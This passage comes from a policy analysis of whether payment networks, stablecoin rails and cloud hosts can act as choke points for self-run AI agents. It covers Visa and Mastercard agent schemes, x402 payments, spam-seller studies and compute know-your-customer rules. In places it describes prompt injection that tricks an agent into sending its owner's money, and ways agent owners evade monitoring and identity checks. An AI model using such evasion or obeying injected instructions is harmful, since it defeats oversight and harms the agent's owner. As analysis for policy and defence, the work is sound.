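The argument's fourth premise is that enough services refuse agents without credentials to leave those agents nowhere else to go. Payment companies look best placed to make this true, because much of what an agent might need costs money, and Visa and Mastercard carry most card payments outside China. An agent that one airline refuses can try another, but both airlines probably take the same cards.

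### One card purchase

Suppose the traveller's self-run agent buys the ticket to Lisbon with the traveller's own card. It types the card number, expiry date and security code into the airline's payment form, as a person would. Then:

1. The airline sends the card details to its payment processor, which acts for the airline's bank (the acquirer).
2. The processor sends the card network a request for approval.
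3. The network forwards the request to the bank that issued the card.
4. The issuing bank checks the traveller's balance and compares the purchase with their usual spending. It may also ask the traveller to confirm, for instance in the banking app.
5. The bank's answer returns along the same route, and the airline issues the ticket.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
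| Airline | The visit to its site, the passenger's name and the flight | Whether the cardholder agreed to the purchase |
| Processor and acquirer | The card details, the amount, the seller and often some data about the browser | What the traveller told the agent to do |
| Network | The card number, the amount, and the seller's name, country and line of business | The visit to the site |
| Issuing bank | Everything the network forwards, plus the cardholder's identity and past spending | The visit to the site, unless the airline shares data about it |

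None of the companies involved in the payment can see the model, and an ordinary payment request doesn't record whether a person or a program filled in the form. The airline has the best chance of recognising the agent, but it knows little about the cardholder. The bank has that information but sees hardly anything of the visit to the airline's website.

### The card networks' agent schemes

Visa and Mastercard have each built a scheme that combines these two kinds of knowledge. Visa announced its Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, the company behind an agent first applies to a programme called Visa Intelligent Commerce. Each agent that Visa approves gets a key for signing its web requests. The agent signs every request it sends to a shop and indicates whether it is browsing or buying. It can also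 show whether its customer has an account there and supply payment details. The shop, or the network company that delivers its pages, checks the signature against Visa's registry of approved agents.

The signature works much like Web Bot Auth. Visa adds a list of keys to trust, which a site using Web Bot Auth alone has to find or compile itself. In *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, Visa tells merchants that a valid signature means the request is unaltered and comes from a trustworthy source. How much merchants can rely on that assurance depends on Visa's vetting of agents. Visa did not tell VentureBeat its specific criteria or how many agents it had approved.

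The scheme also keeps the real card number out of the purchase. The customer adds a card once, and Visa issues a token, a stand-in number that works only within set limits. The customer then sets up a passkey, a cryptographic key tied to their own phone or computer, and uses it to approve purchases. Visa says that if the passkey setup fails, the agent's provider needs special approval to create a purchase instruction for that customer. The passkey gives the bank evidence that the cardholder agreed, which an ordinary card payment often lacks.

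Mastercard's Agent Pay is similar. *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* (Fourez, 2025) explains that Mastercard registers and verifies agents before they can pay with what it calls agentic tokens. A token fits the card fields of a normal checkout form, so a shop doesn't have to change its site. The shop's network provider can check the agent's Web Bot Auth signature and block traffic it doesn't trust. According to Mastercard, the issuing bank, the acquirer and the merchant could all see that an agent was buying in Australia's first Agent Pay purchases.

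On 10 September 2026 the two networks and Ant International, a payments group that connects digital wallets across Asia and beyond, announced that they would work on a common Know Your Agent framework. Business Wire's *Ant International, Mastercard and Visa Initiate Collaboration on Know-Your-Agent Interoperability* (2026) sets out its main elements:

- Every agent has a link to a validated operator, cardholder or business.
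- Every agent passes an assessment of its security and behaviour.
- The networks monitor its transactions continuously.

So far this is mostly a plan. The companies say they will explore common principles, and each will keep its own approval process, as Reuters also reported. But the separate schemes are already in use. *Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) notes that Visa announced live agent purchases in Europe in July with more than 30 issuers and merchants, and that Mastercard says all its European issuers can handle Agent Pay.

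### Whether a self-run agent can enrol

Visa's scheme is open to companies, but a private person would struggle to join it. Independent developers can experiment with test data, but to make live payments they need a business identifier and an entry in Visa's agent registry, and they must pass certification and security checks. Visa must approve the move from testing to certification, and again from certification to live use. Connecting to the test system takes about ten business days.

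A smaller company can join through an intermediary, which Visa calls an Agent Enabler. The enabler connects to Visa and manages the technical side for several agent providers. The enabler must still register each provider's legal name and website, and either a business number (such as a VAT number) or details of the provider's relationship with an acquirer.

A hobbyist could set up a company to meet these conditions, but hardly anyone who buys only two flights a year would do so. If Visa allowed it, an enrolled company could instead take orders from self-run agents. OpenClaw would choose the flight, the traveller would approve it with a passkey, and the company would pay. The company could set spending limits or refuse orders, which would give it some of the control that a hosted agent's owner has, but only over payments.

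The Know Your Agent framework might be easier to join, because linking an agent to a cardholder would satisfy its traceability rule. Its assessment of behaviour is the greater obstacle, because Mastercard could test a standard release of OpenClaw with a particular model, but the agent's owner can change the software or the model afterwards.

Birch notes that even for agents that do enrol, the schemes alone don't provide portable, legally recognised proof of whom an agent acts for or what that person authorised. He thinks Europe's digital identity system could supply that proof.

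### Paying with the owner's card

PPC Land's *Mastercard bets future payments run through AI agents instead of people* quotes Mastercard's claim that "only registered agents can transact". This is true of Agent Pay's tokens but not of Mastercard's network as a whole, because an unregistered agent can type its owner's card number into a form, and the network will process the payment like any other online purchase.

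Some companies already sell cards for AI agents to use. *AI Agent Payment Solutions in 2026, Compared*, a guide from the card company Privacy, recommends virtual cards, which are extra card numbers with spending limits. The guide says the network schemes aren't something you would hand to OpenClaw today. Privacy has a product to sell, but it is right that virtual cards work wherever shops accept cards, without any special arrangement with the shop.

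When an agent buys something with a card, its owner is not anonymous, because the issuing bank has normally verified who holds the card and the police can ask it who paid. A card therefore already provides a kind of identity binding for purchases, without Visa or the seller having to recognise the agent. This deters people from using their own cards to buy things for a crime. But criminals can use stolen cards, and some shops sell prepaid gift cards to people who show no identification. Visa reported preventing 40 billion dollars of fraud in the year to September 2023, and VentureBeat notes that much of it involved bots that guessed card numbers until one worked.

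A bank can ask the owner to confirm, but Visa lets banks verify a cardholder during enrolment with codes sent by text message or email, which the agent may be able to read. A prompt that requires a fingerprint on the owner's phone is much harder for the agent to answer.

Payment networks could require a registered token for every purchase by an agent and fine shops that break the rule, but shops would then have to recognise agents, which is difficult. Banks could instead require a fingerprint or similar confirmation for every online purchase. Nobody would then need to recognise agents, but the check would slow down every shopper and would not stop an agent's dishonest owner.

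The networks show little sign of wanting to shut out self-run agents. They earn fees on purchases whether a person or an agent fills in the form. In *Before the music stops* (Ohanian and Fanning, 2026), two Mastercard executives discuss OpenClaw. Their main concern is prompt injection, where hidden instructions on a web page trick an agent into, for example, sending its owner's money to a stranger. They call for common security standards and don't propose refusing OpenClaw's payments. So for now, a self-run agent with a working card can buy from most shops that don't detect it.

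### When spam sellers lost their banks

The strongest evidence that payments can be a choke point comes from research on spam in the early 2010s. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) examined everything a spammer needed to make money, from web addresses and servers to banks. The researchers collected three months of spam containing nearly a billion links and followed the links to shops that sold medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these shops belonged to one of 45 affiliate programmes, businesses that supplied the goods and took payments while independent spammers brought in customers for a commission.

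To identify the banks, the researchers attempted 120 purchases. The card issuer approved 76 of them, and 56 led to a charge. With the issuer's help, the researchers traced the payments to the sellers' acquiring banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study, measured by the volume of spam.

Banks were much harder to replace than other parts of the business. A seller could buy a new web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a bank meant finding another that would accept such a risky customer and then waiting days or weeks for a new account. Levchenko and colleagues suggested that American card issuers could refuse certain payments to the few banks that served these sellers, which would not require the issuers to find the spammers or take down any websites.

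*Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), examined what happened when companies put pressure on those accounts. The researchers followed programmes selling counterfeit medicines and software for about two years, making purchases to see which banks each programme used. Over the same period, brand owners made test purchases and complained to the card networks. The networks passed the complaints to the acquirers, which could face fines if they kept the sellers as customers.

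After the closures, programmes struggled to replace their lost accounts, and the counterfeit software trade suffered particularly badly. One person in the business wrote on a forum that Visa was "burning us with napalm". Repeated complaints were important because a programme that lost a single account could often move its sales to another bank.

The sellers also tried to identify and reject investigators' orders, and some demanded a phone call or a copy of an identity document before completing a sale. These checks made test purchases harder but drove away genuine customers, so the campaign reduced sales even where it failed to close an account.

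### Receiving money and spending it

The spam sellers needed merchant accounts to receive card payments from thousands of strangers. Acquirers have reason to be careful about who gets these accounts, since they may have to cover refunds if a merchant disappears. A harmful agent may only need to make payments. It might pay for a domain name, a phone number or a few hours on a server, and then steal information or send threats without charging a card.

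Spending money requires much less from the payment system than accepting payments does. Thousands of banks issue hundreds of millions of cards to ordinary people. When an acquirer closes a merchant account, the seller can't charge any of its customers until it finds another acquirer, but when a bank closes a card, the buyer loses only that card. The buyer may have other cards, and a thief may have many stolen card numbers.

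Investigators would also find it harder to identify the accounts. Spam sellers advertised to the public, so a researcher could place an order and see which bank took the money. Buyers don't advertise, and buying a telephone number for a scam looks much the same as buying one for a small business. The network learns what the number was for only if someone investigates later.

The spam studies are a better guide where an agent has to collect card payments from many victims. If a self-run agent set up fake shops, it would need merchant accounts or a payment company willing to act for it, and cutting off that access could work as it did against the pharmacies. The same applies to a person who sells monthly subscriptions to a harmful agent. In the formula, *g* (the share of attempts that reach a service that demands credentials) could be high for these harms, since anyone who opens a merchant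 account already has to identify themselves. It will be much lower for harms that need only a few small purchases.

A seller who loses card payments may still be able to ask for cryptocurrency. This was of little use to the spam sellers, because few of their customers had any. It is more useful to a blackmailer, who needs to persuade only one victim to buy some.

### How an agent pays with a stablecoin

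A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to keep at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Agents that pay in stablecoins most often use USDC, issued by the American company Circle. People hold it at an address on a blockchain, a public record of transactions that many computers maintain. Whoever has the private key to an address can spend the money there.

A customer of a cryptocurrency exchange can leave the key with the exchange, while in a self-held wallet the owner's own software keeps it. A program can create a self-held wallet in less than a second, without applying, giving a name or using a bank. A self-run agent can therefore have its own wallet as easily as it can have a Web Bot Auth key.

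The payment protocol x402, which the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025, lets an agent use such a wallet on the web. Suppose a site sells fare data for two cents per request. The purchase goes as follows:

1. The traveller's agent asks for the data.
2. The site replies with the code 402, which means "Payment Required", and states the price and the address to pay.
3. The agent signs an authorisation to transfer two cents of USDC and sends it with a new request.
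4. A company called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits it to the blockchain. It also pays the blockchain's transaction fee, known as gas.
5. The site sends the data.

An x402 payment doesn't require a name at any step. The site learns which address paid, but, as Daodu points out, not whom the agent represents or whether that person approved the purchase. A site could also ask for an x401 identity proof, but x402 works without one. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that, on the blockchain, an agent's payment looks the same as any other USDC transfer made with a signed authorisation.

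The card networks haven't opposed this alternative. When the foundation that maintains x402 launched in July 2026, Visa and Mastercard were among its 40 members. Visa had already said it was working with Coinbase to make the Trusted Agent Protocol compatible with x402.

### How much of the x402 traffic is real

Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis for Base, a blockchain that Coinbase helped create. Total x402 payments there grew from roughly 1,500 in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents, too little to cover the usual fee on a card payment. Developers typically put some USDC in an agent's wallet and let the agent buy data, computing power or help from another AI model without asking each time.

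Chainalysis also found signs that people were no longer just trying the system out. The median time between a wallet's first deposit and its first payment fell from 73 days to 18 minutes, and about 90% of active wallets that qualified for the analysis received more money within 30 days.

But a payment count is very easy to inflate. Since the facilitator pays the gas, someone who controls two wallets can send the same dollar back and forth millions of times at almost no cost. To estimate how much of the traffic was of this kind, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*) examined 136.7 million x402 payments on Base over 280 days to 23 June 2026. The payments totalled 44.1 million dollars and averaged about 32 cents each.

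The researchers looked for fake payments by tracing where the money came from and where it went. Signs of automation weren't enough to identify them, because genuine agents also make many small, regular payments. The researchers grouped wallets that appeared to belong together, for example because the same unusual source had first funded them, and checked whether each payment went to a wallet outside the sender's group.

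- In 21% of payments, the payer and recipient were the same wallet, or the money circulated in a closed loop. Ling and colleagues call these payments fictitious. They made up 54% of the total value.
- Another 64% of payments stayed within a group of linked wallets. Some may be legitimate, since a company that manages wallets for many customers can produce the same pattern.
- The remaining 15% went to a recipient outside any group that the researchers could link to the payer.

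The value of genuine trade therefore lies somewhere between 187,861 dollars and 20.3 million dollars. The lower figure is what the researchers could trace to services they identified from the main x402 catalogue, and the upper figure is the most that they could not show to be fictitious. The catalogue's 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least 10 dollars.

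*Opening Bell* (2026), by Copper, a company that stores cryptocurrency for institutions, also concluded that most of the activity was artificial. Payments that wallets on Base made to themselves in a single month accounted for 44% of the total across Base and another blockchain, Solana. Copper estimated genuine payments on Base at about $29 million. This is higher than Ling and colleagues' upper limit, probably because Copper removed only the most obvious anomalies.

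Chainalysis's head of research expects exponential growth, but the company's third-quarter total is barely above what Ling and colleagues had counted by late June. Different counting rules may explain this, or growth may have slowed sharply over the summer.

Agents' payments through x402 are tiny by value. Visa handled 15.2 trillion dollars in its 2024 financial year, and at that rate it would process the entire 44.1 million dollars paid through x402 in about a minute and a half. Consumer agents also mostly buy different things from those sold through x402. Birch cites Meta's report that purchases through its agent Muse averaged more than 200 dollars. Someone who wants an agent to book a flight still needs a card or something similar at most airlines.

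This limits how far a self-run agent can support itself with stablecoins today, but it offers little reassurance about harmful agents. An attacker needs only the few suppliers required for a particular attack to accept USDC, so a small market may be enough.

### Where identity checks remain

The most important check is at the exchange where people turn bank money into stablecoins. In most large economies, exchanges have to verify their customers' identities. If the traveller buys $50 of USDC at an exchange and sends it to the agent's wallet, the exchange has a record of who bought it and which wallet received it. Because the blockchain is public, investigators can follow the money from there.

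The trail is less useful when the money has changed hands. A wallet can receive USDC from another private wallet, and some agents can earn their own money. An investigator may be able to trace the tokens to someone who passed an identity check, but that person may have sold them to a stranger months earlier.

Circle, which issues the stablecoin USDC, is another gatekeeper because it can freeze USDC by blocking an address from sending or receiving it. In August 2022 it did this to addresses that the US government had sanctioned over Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency comes from. Unlike an exchange, Circle can act against a wallet whose owner has never been its customer, but someone first has to connect the address to wrongdoing. An agent's owner can also spread money over many addresses or exchange it for a cryptocurrency such as bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze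 it.

Facilitators could check identities too. Ling and colleagues identified only 30 on Base, and one dominated, so a few companies could in theory impose a rule on most x402 payments. But no company controls who joins x402 the way card networks control who joins theirs. New facilitators can enter, and a buyer and seller who both wanted to avoid the rule could use another facilitator or transfer USDC directly.

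Unlike a card, a stablecoin separates the identity check from the purchase. A card issuer knows its customer and can decline each payment. An exchange also knows its customer, but can't control what happens after the customer withdraws the money. Circle, which issues USDC, can block later payments but usually doesn't know who is making them.

### Rules for self-held wallets

Laws against money laundering mostly regulate the businesses that transact with self-held wallets rather than the wallets themselves. The Financial Action Task Force, through which governments coordinate these laws, sets the international standard. Its "travel rule" requires exchanges and similar businesses to collect the names of a transfer's sender and recipient and pass them to the business at the other end. No business runs a self-held wallet, so an exchange dealing with one has to get the information from its own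 customer.

The European Union's version has applied since 30 December 2024. An exchange must record who is on each side of a transfer to or from a self-held wallet, whatever the amount. If a customer moves more than 1,000 euros to or from such a wallet, the exchange must also assess whether the customer controls it. The law doesn't cover transfers between two people that don't go through such a business.

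An exchange would therefore record the traveller's transfer of 50 euros to the agent's wallet without having to check that the wallet belongs to the traveller. When the agent then spends the money at a site that also holds its own keys, nobody has to identify the owner of either wallet. It is less clear how the rule applies to a facilitator, which submits the payment but never holds the money.

American law takes a similar approach. The GENIUS Act, which Congress passed in July 2025 and which takes effect by January 2027, requires stablecoin issuers to follow money-laundering rules and to be able to freeze tokens when legally required. It exempts direct transfers between individuals and doesn't regulate the software people use to hold their own tokens. In December 2020, the US Treasury proposed requiring banks and exchanges to report large transfers to self-held wallets and identify the people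 behind them, but it never adopted the rule.

Governments could go further and bar businesses from accepting money from any wallet without a verified owner. Each payment to a shop or data seller that obeyed would then be tied to an identity, as card payments are. The rule would burden everyone who holds their own tokens, including people who do so because no bank will serve them. It would also be hard to enforce against small sellers abroad, who can publish a wallet address and start taking payments the same day.

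### Cloudflare's wallets

Cloudflare can encourage identification without a law because so many websites use its services. On 4 August 2026 it announced Cloudflare Wallets and a related service, cloudflare.pay. PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Issues AI Agents a Wallet and Identity* (2026) reports that they give agents running on Cloudflare's platform a stable identity and let the agents buy things within limits their creators set. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, described the identity as a link to the person or organisation that owns the agent.

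Yet Manic (2026) notes in *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents Wallets That Pay For What They Access* that the identity is optional. Cloudflare had earlier let sites charge crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk, and Manic writes that paid access now extends to any caller and any resource. The wallets don't give an identity to an agent on someone's home computer, because it is not on Cloudflare's platform, but the agent may not need one if a site accepts money from any caller.

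Sites have good commercial reasons to accept that arrangement. A publisher whose main complaint is that agents don't look at its adverts can solve this by charging them two cents a page. Requiring a name as well would drive away some paying visitors and bring in no extra money. Payment can thus remove one reason sites demand credentials, and an agent with a few dollars of USDC could use those sites without disclosing its owner.

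## Cloud hosts and other sellers of computing power

An agent with its own stablecoin wallet can avoid banks and card networks, but it still needs a computer to run on. If its owner rents one, the company renting it out can switch the agent off, which no airline or bank can do. Whether an owner has to rent depends mainly on how much memory the model needs.

### What fits on a home computer

A model runs at a useful speed only if its parameters fit in fast memory. The memory it needs is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up. Parameters often take 16 bits (two bytes) each, but users can round them to 4 bits (half a byte) with a modest loss of quality. A model with 30 billion parameters then needs

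**30 billion × 0.5 bytes = 15 GB**

The largest open-weight models have a trillion parameters or more. Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in 2025, has one trillion and needs

**1 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 500 GB**

An agent also needs memory for the text it is working on, and it needs more as it reads more pages. The prices below are approximate and from 2025.

| Model | Hardware that can hold it | Price |
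|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | One home graphics card with 32 GB | 2,000 dollars at launch, often more in shops |
| 1 trillion parameters | Two Apple desktop computers with 512 GB each | 19,000 dollars |
| 1 trillion parameters | Eight rented server chips with 80 GB each | 24 dollars an hour, at 3 dollars per chip |

Two desktop computers can run Kimi K2 because it uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token (a fragment of a word). They read about 16 GB from memory per token, so at 800 GB a second they can produce at most 50 tokens a second, which is enough for one agent but not for hundreds. A small company or a criminal group could afford the two computers, but most private individuals would have to rent computing power.

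A model of about 30 billion parameters can already do useful work as an agent. In July 2025 Mistral's Devstral Small, which has 24 billion parameters, fixed just over half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real faults in open-source software. Epoch AI estimated that summer that models that run on a home computer trail the best ones by up to a year. If that is still true, a home computer can now run models roughly as capable as those the leading companies offered in late 2025, when the best models completed about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person a few hours. Small models probably trail further on long tasks than their test scores suggest, but most bookings and scams are short tasks.

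### Other reasons to rent

Some owners rent servers even though their model would run on a computer at home. A rented server stays on all night and has a public address, which an agent needs to run a website. Someone with hundreds of agents also needs more computing power than one graphics card provides.

The agent software and the model can run in different places. OpenClaw needs little computing power, so a small server for a few dollars a month is enough if the model runs elsewhere. The traveller could also keep OpenClaw on a laptop and rent eight server chips for the model, but those chips cost 24 dollars an hour, however little the agent does. For two bookings a year, it is far cheaper to pay an inference company a few cents for the text the model processes, so most hobbyists who want a large model are likely to do that.

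### What a host can see

A host knows who pays, or at least whose payment details it has. Hosting companies told the US Commerce Department that there is no uniform practice among them for what to collect before opening an account, but that they normally require an email address and a payment method. The department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published their answers with a proposed rule on customer checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

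A host also knows how much computing power its customers use. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, explain that a host records the type of chip and the hours of use because it bills for them. It usually knows how the chips are linked, since the customer specifies this when ordering. But its contracts generally bar it from examining what the customer runs. Some hosts sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware protections to make the customer's data unreadable even to the host.

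Suppose the traveller rents a machine and runs both OpenClaw and Kimi K2 on it. The host could notice a 500 GB download from a website that distributes models and guess what the machine is for. It could then see encrypted connections to an airline, but not whether the agent was comparing fares or trying stolen passwords.

An inference company receives far more information, because every step of the agent's task passes through its servers.

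| Information | Host that rents out a machine | Inference company |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's payment details | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of use | Chip-hours and data traffic | Amount of text processed |
| Which model runs | Not normally | Yes |
| The agent's instructions and next steps | Not normally | Yes, for the requests it handles |
| Sites the agent visits | Their addresses, if the agent software runs there | Whatever appears in the text |

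An inference company can look for signs of fraud or hacking much as the maker of a closed model can. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) assessed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict deployed models and found that the basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. But this finding assumes that the operator cooperates and that the user is no more than moderately skilled. When someone runs their own agent, the user is also the operator, so the assumption of cooperation fails. It can also fail at an inference company that competes for customers by promising not to keep their prompts. An agent's owner can also divide a task among several companies so that none of them sees all of it.

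### How a host can act on a complaint

Hosts rarely know what their machines are doing, so they depend on other people to report harm. If an agent on a rented server attacks a website, the website's owner can look up the IP address, find the host and complain. The host can then shut down the machine and check who paid for it. Shutting it down stops everything the agent was doing from that machine, whereas an airline's refusal stops one booking.

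The complaint goes to the wrong company if only the model is on the rented machine. When OpenClaw runs on a laptop, the website's records show the laptop's home connection, not the company whose chips run the model. An owner who loses a server can also rent another. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for its rule, saying that foreign attackers could quickly move from one American server to another.

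American privacy law limits what a host may report on its own initiative. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, a June 2026 announcement from the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, states that companies generally may not disclose customers' content or records to the government. A host that suspects a foreign adversary of misusing its machines therefore takes a legal risk if it reports this. The bill is meant to remove that risk. Police can still obtain records through the courts, but they first have to know which host to ask.

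### Know-your-customer checks for computing power

Banks must verify their customers' identities before serving them, which is known as a know-your-customer check. Egan and Heim proposed a similar duty for companies that sell computing power. A host would verify the identity of any customer whose use approached a set threshold, find out who ultimately owned the customer's business, keep records and report high-risk cases to the government. The government could then order the host to stop serving a particular customer.

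Egan and Heim's proposal covered training new models and left running finished ones outside its scope. They suggested setting the threshold at the computing power used to train models like GPT-4, at an estimated cost of 50 million dollars. They expected little burden because hardly any customers would be near the threshold. Most use far less, and the few who use more usually negotiate orders of that size with a sales team anyway.

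They also drew lessons from banking. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs into smaller ones. A customer could similarly spread a large computing job over several hosts, and competition law may restrict what hosts can tell one another. Banks also largely ignored the reporting law for more than a decade, until a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports.

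The Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 would have required American hosts to verify the identity of all their foreign customers and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. Hosts would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The identity check would have applied whatever the customer used the server for, so it would have covered a French hobbyist who rented an American server for OpenClaw, but not an American who did the same.

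The rule never took effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still lists it as a proposal. Ansari reports that the government has revoked the 2023 executive order behind the reporting duty. The identity check comes from an earlier order, which President Trump signed in January 2021.

Members of Congress have since tried to legislate. The U.S. House of Representatives' *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), a bill that Gottheimer drafted in January 2026, would order the department to make hosts verify their foreign customers. Its stated purpose is to find out whether certain foreign entities are using American data centres to train AI models. The June bill has a similar aim. Its co-sponsor John Moolenaar says in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer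 Lead Bipartisan Legislation to Close Loophole* that it will require cloud companies to verify their users' identity.

The Remote Access Security Act has made more progress. American export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China but generally allow Chinese companies to rent the same chips over the internet. The House voted 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 to let the Commerce Department regulate such rentals, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The Senate had not voted as of 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The act covers only foreign persons, and the department would decide which chips, countries and uses to restrict. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a briefing by the think tank IAPS, argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too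 narrowly.

### What would change if the checks covered agents

An agent would never reach the thresholds designed for training. The revoked American order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's AI Act, which is in force, sets the threshold at 10²⁵. A server chip of the kind in the table performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Eight running continuously perform about 2.5 × 10²³ in a year, so they would need 40 years to reach the European threshold and 400 for the American one. Ansari points out that neither law imposes any duty for running a model.

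A rule for agents could instead apply to anyone who rents 500 GB of fast memory at once, which is about what a trillion-parameter model needs. That would include many universities and small companies that have nothing to do with agents. It would also lack the advantage Egan and Heim saw in their own rule, a wide gap between ordinary customers and those of interest. One server can run dozens of agents or none. Many scams also need only a small model, which could run below the threshold.

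Without a threshold, the number of checks becomes very large. The Commerce Department estimated that verifying a customer would take 20 minutes and cost about $39. Its highest estimate for all the checks was $71.5 million a year, which implies about 1.8 million checks of foreign customers alone. Other compliance costs, such as updating procedures, brought the total to as much as $171.7 million a year.

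The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting companies, called these figures far too low. It cited a survey in which banks put the cost of one customer review at 500 to 4,500 dollars. At 500 dollars each, 1.8 million checks would cost about 900 million dollars. This probably overstates the cost, because a bank's review of a large corporate client involves much more than checking one person's passport. The coalition objected more convincingly that a host can't tell which customers are foreign without checking everyone, so a rule for foreigners would in practice apply to Americans too.

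The coalition also complained that the rule's definition of a host was too vague. It covered services that provide computing resources on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined", which the coalition feared could include blogging platforms. For agents, however, the definition may be too narrow. An inference company's customer sends text to a model that the company has already installed, and arguably runs no software of their own. The checks could then apply to hosts but not to inference companies, which see far more of what an agent does.

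Checks at inference companies would raise harder privacy questions. Training customers are few and place large, long orders, whereas an inference company handles a constant stream of small requests, many of them sent by programs. Ansari notes that monitoring each request intrudes on users' privacy in a way that monitoring a training run does not. An agent that manages its owner's email sends private messages to the model, and verifying the owner's identity would attach a name to them. A company could verify customers without reading their requests, but it would then learn little more about their agents than a host does.

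It is also uncertain how much abuse identity checks would prevent. The police can already trace card payments, so the checks matter mainly for people who use stolen cards or cryptocurrency, and these people may also have stolen identity documents. The coalition quotes a presidential advisory committee's finding that checking foreign customers was unlikely to reduce the abuse of American servers. The committee's members come largely from telecoms and technology companies, which would bear the cost. But ITIF, a think tank that shared the rule's goal, also predicted in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. The department acknowledged that it lacked the data to put a value on the benefits. Gottheimer's January bill would help fill that gap by requiring annual reports on how many foreign customers use hosts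 maliciously.

### Large hosts, small hosts and hosts abroad

The hosting market looks concentrated enough for a few companies to enforce a rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security described it as "dominated by four large providers". By common industry estimates for 2025, Amazon had about 30% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%. Egan and Heim write that American technology companies own most of the world's large data centres.

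But shares of spending mostly reflect what large companies buy, and an agent's owner needs only one machine. The bureau could not say how many small hosts exist, and estimated that its rule would affect between 25 and 1,837 American firms. On marketplaces such as Vast.ai, people rent out their own graphics cards to strangers. If the four largest hosts checked every customer, offenders could go to the hundreds of others.

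Freshfields describes data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East that rent advanced chips to customers in countries where American law restricts the chips' sale. Egan and Heim warned that if the United States acted alone, customers who valued privacy could move to hosts in countries with lighter rules. They suggested that the United States could ultimately use its control over chip exports to make other countries adopt the checks.

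The American government has been hesitant to use that power. In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required its approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world, as Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported. Even if the government used them, export controls would have little effect on a host that uses Chinese chips or already has the American ones it needs.

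A few hosts make a business of ignoring complaints. In July 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned one of them, the Russian company Aeza, and in November it sanctioned a British company that it said Aeza had used as a front to keep operating. These hosts mainly rent out ordinary servers, which are enough to run agent software or a fake shop. Servers with eight linked AI chips are scarcer and more expensive, so an offender who needs one to run a very large model has fewer sellers to choose from.

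### How long the hosts' advantage lasts

Checks on rentals don't affect people who own their hardware, but a lock built into the chip could. In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) propose that an agent should run only while its chips hold a signed licence for a limited amount of computing. The people affected by the agent could vote to renew or stop the licence. Chandra and colleagues accept that a commercial operator may not want to adopt this, and expect it to be used where a regulator requires it or where an agent's users govern the agent together. The graphics cards people already have at home contain no such lock.

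Hosts therefore matter most for abilities that only very large models have, and smaller models eventually gain each of these abilities. The best open-weight models are about three to eight months behind the best closed ones, and models that run on home computers are up to a year behind. A new ability would then spend roughly four to nine months in open-weight models that most people have to rent hardware to run. These estimates come from different years and tests, so the true period could be shorter or longer.

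Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20% of attempts at one kind of cyberattack need a model too large for the offender's own hardware, and that hosts with identity checks supply 80% of the machines used for those attempts. The checks then reach 16% of all attempts. If models that run on the offender's hardware improve until only 5% of attempts need a larger one, the checks reach 4%, even though no host has relaxed its rules. For scams that a small model can already carry out, the checks reach almost no attempts unless the offender rents machines for another reason.

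The largest models keep improving too, so some newer form of attack will usually still need rented hardware. Checks on hosts could delay its spread by a few months, which helps if defenders use that time to fix the weaknesses it exploits. The checks would do less against fraud, because defenders can't fix people's vulnerability to deception the way they fix flaws in software.

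## What happened when telephone and email networks required authentication

Few services have tried credential checks on agents, so nobody can yet measure how much fraud the checks would prevent. The closest evidence comes from telephone and email networks. Both let strangers contact almost anyone under a false name, and the receiving side of each began to require authentication from senders it doesn't control.

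Requiring authentication can have three separate results: more senders sign what they send (adoption), investigators can trace a harmful message to its sender (tracing), and people lose less money or suffer less abuse (reduced harm). Companies mostly publish figures on adoption, which is the easiest to measure. But higher adoption doesn't necessarily reduce harm, because fraudsters can sign too, and they may have spent the money by the time anyone traces the call.

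### How a phone company signs a call

For decades, callers could make almost any number appear on the recipient's screen, including a bank's. This is known as spoofing. STIR/SHAKEN, the American system for authenticating caller ID, has phone companies vouch for the number. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposed rules from the US telephone regulator, describes how it works. Suppose the airline phones the traveller about a changed flight:

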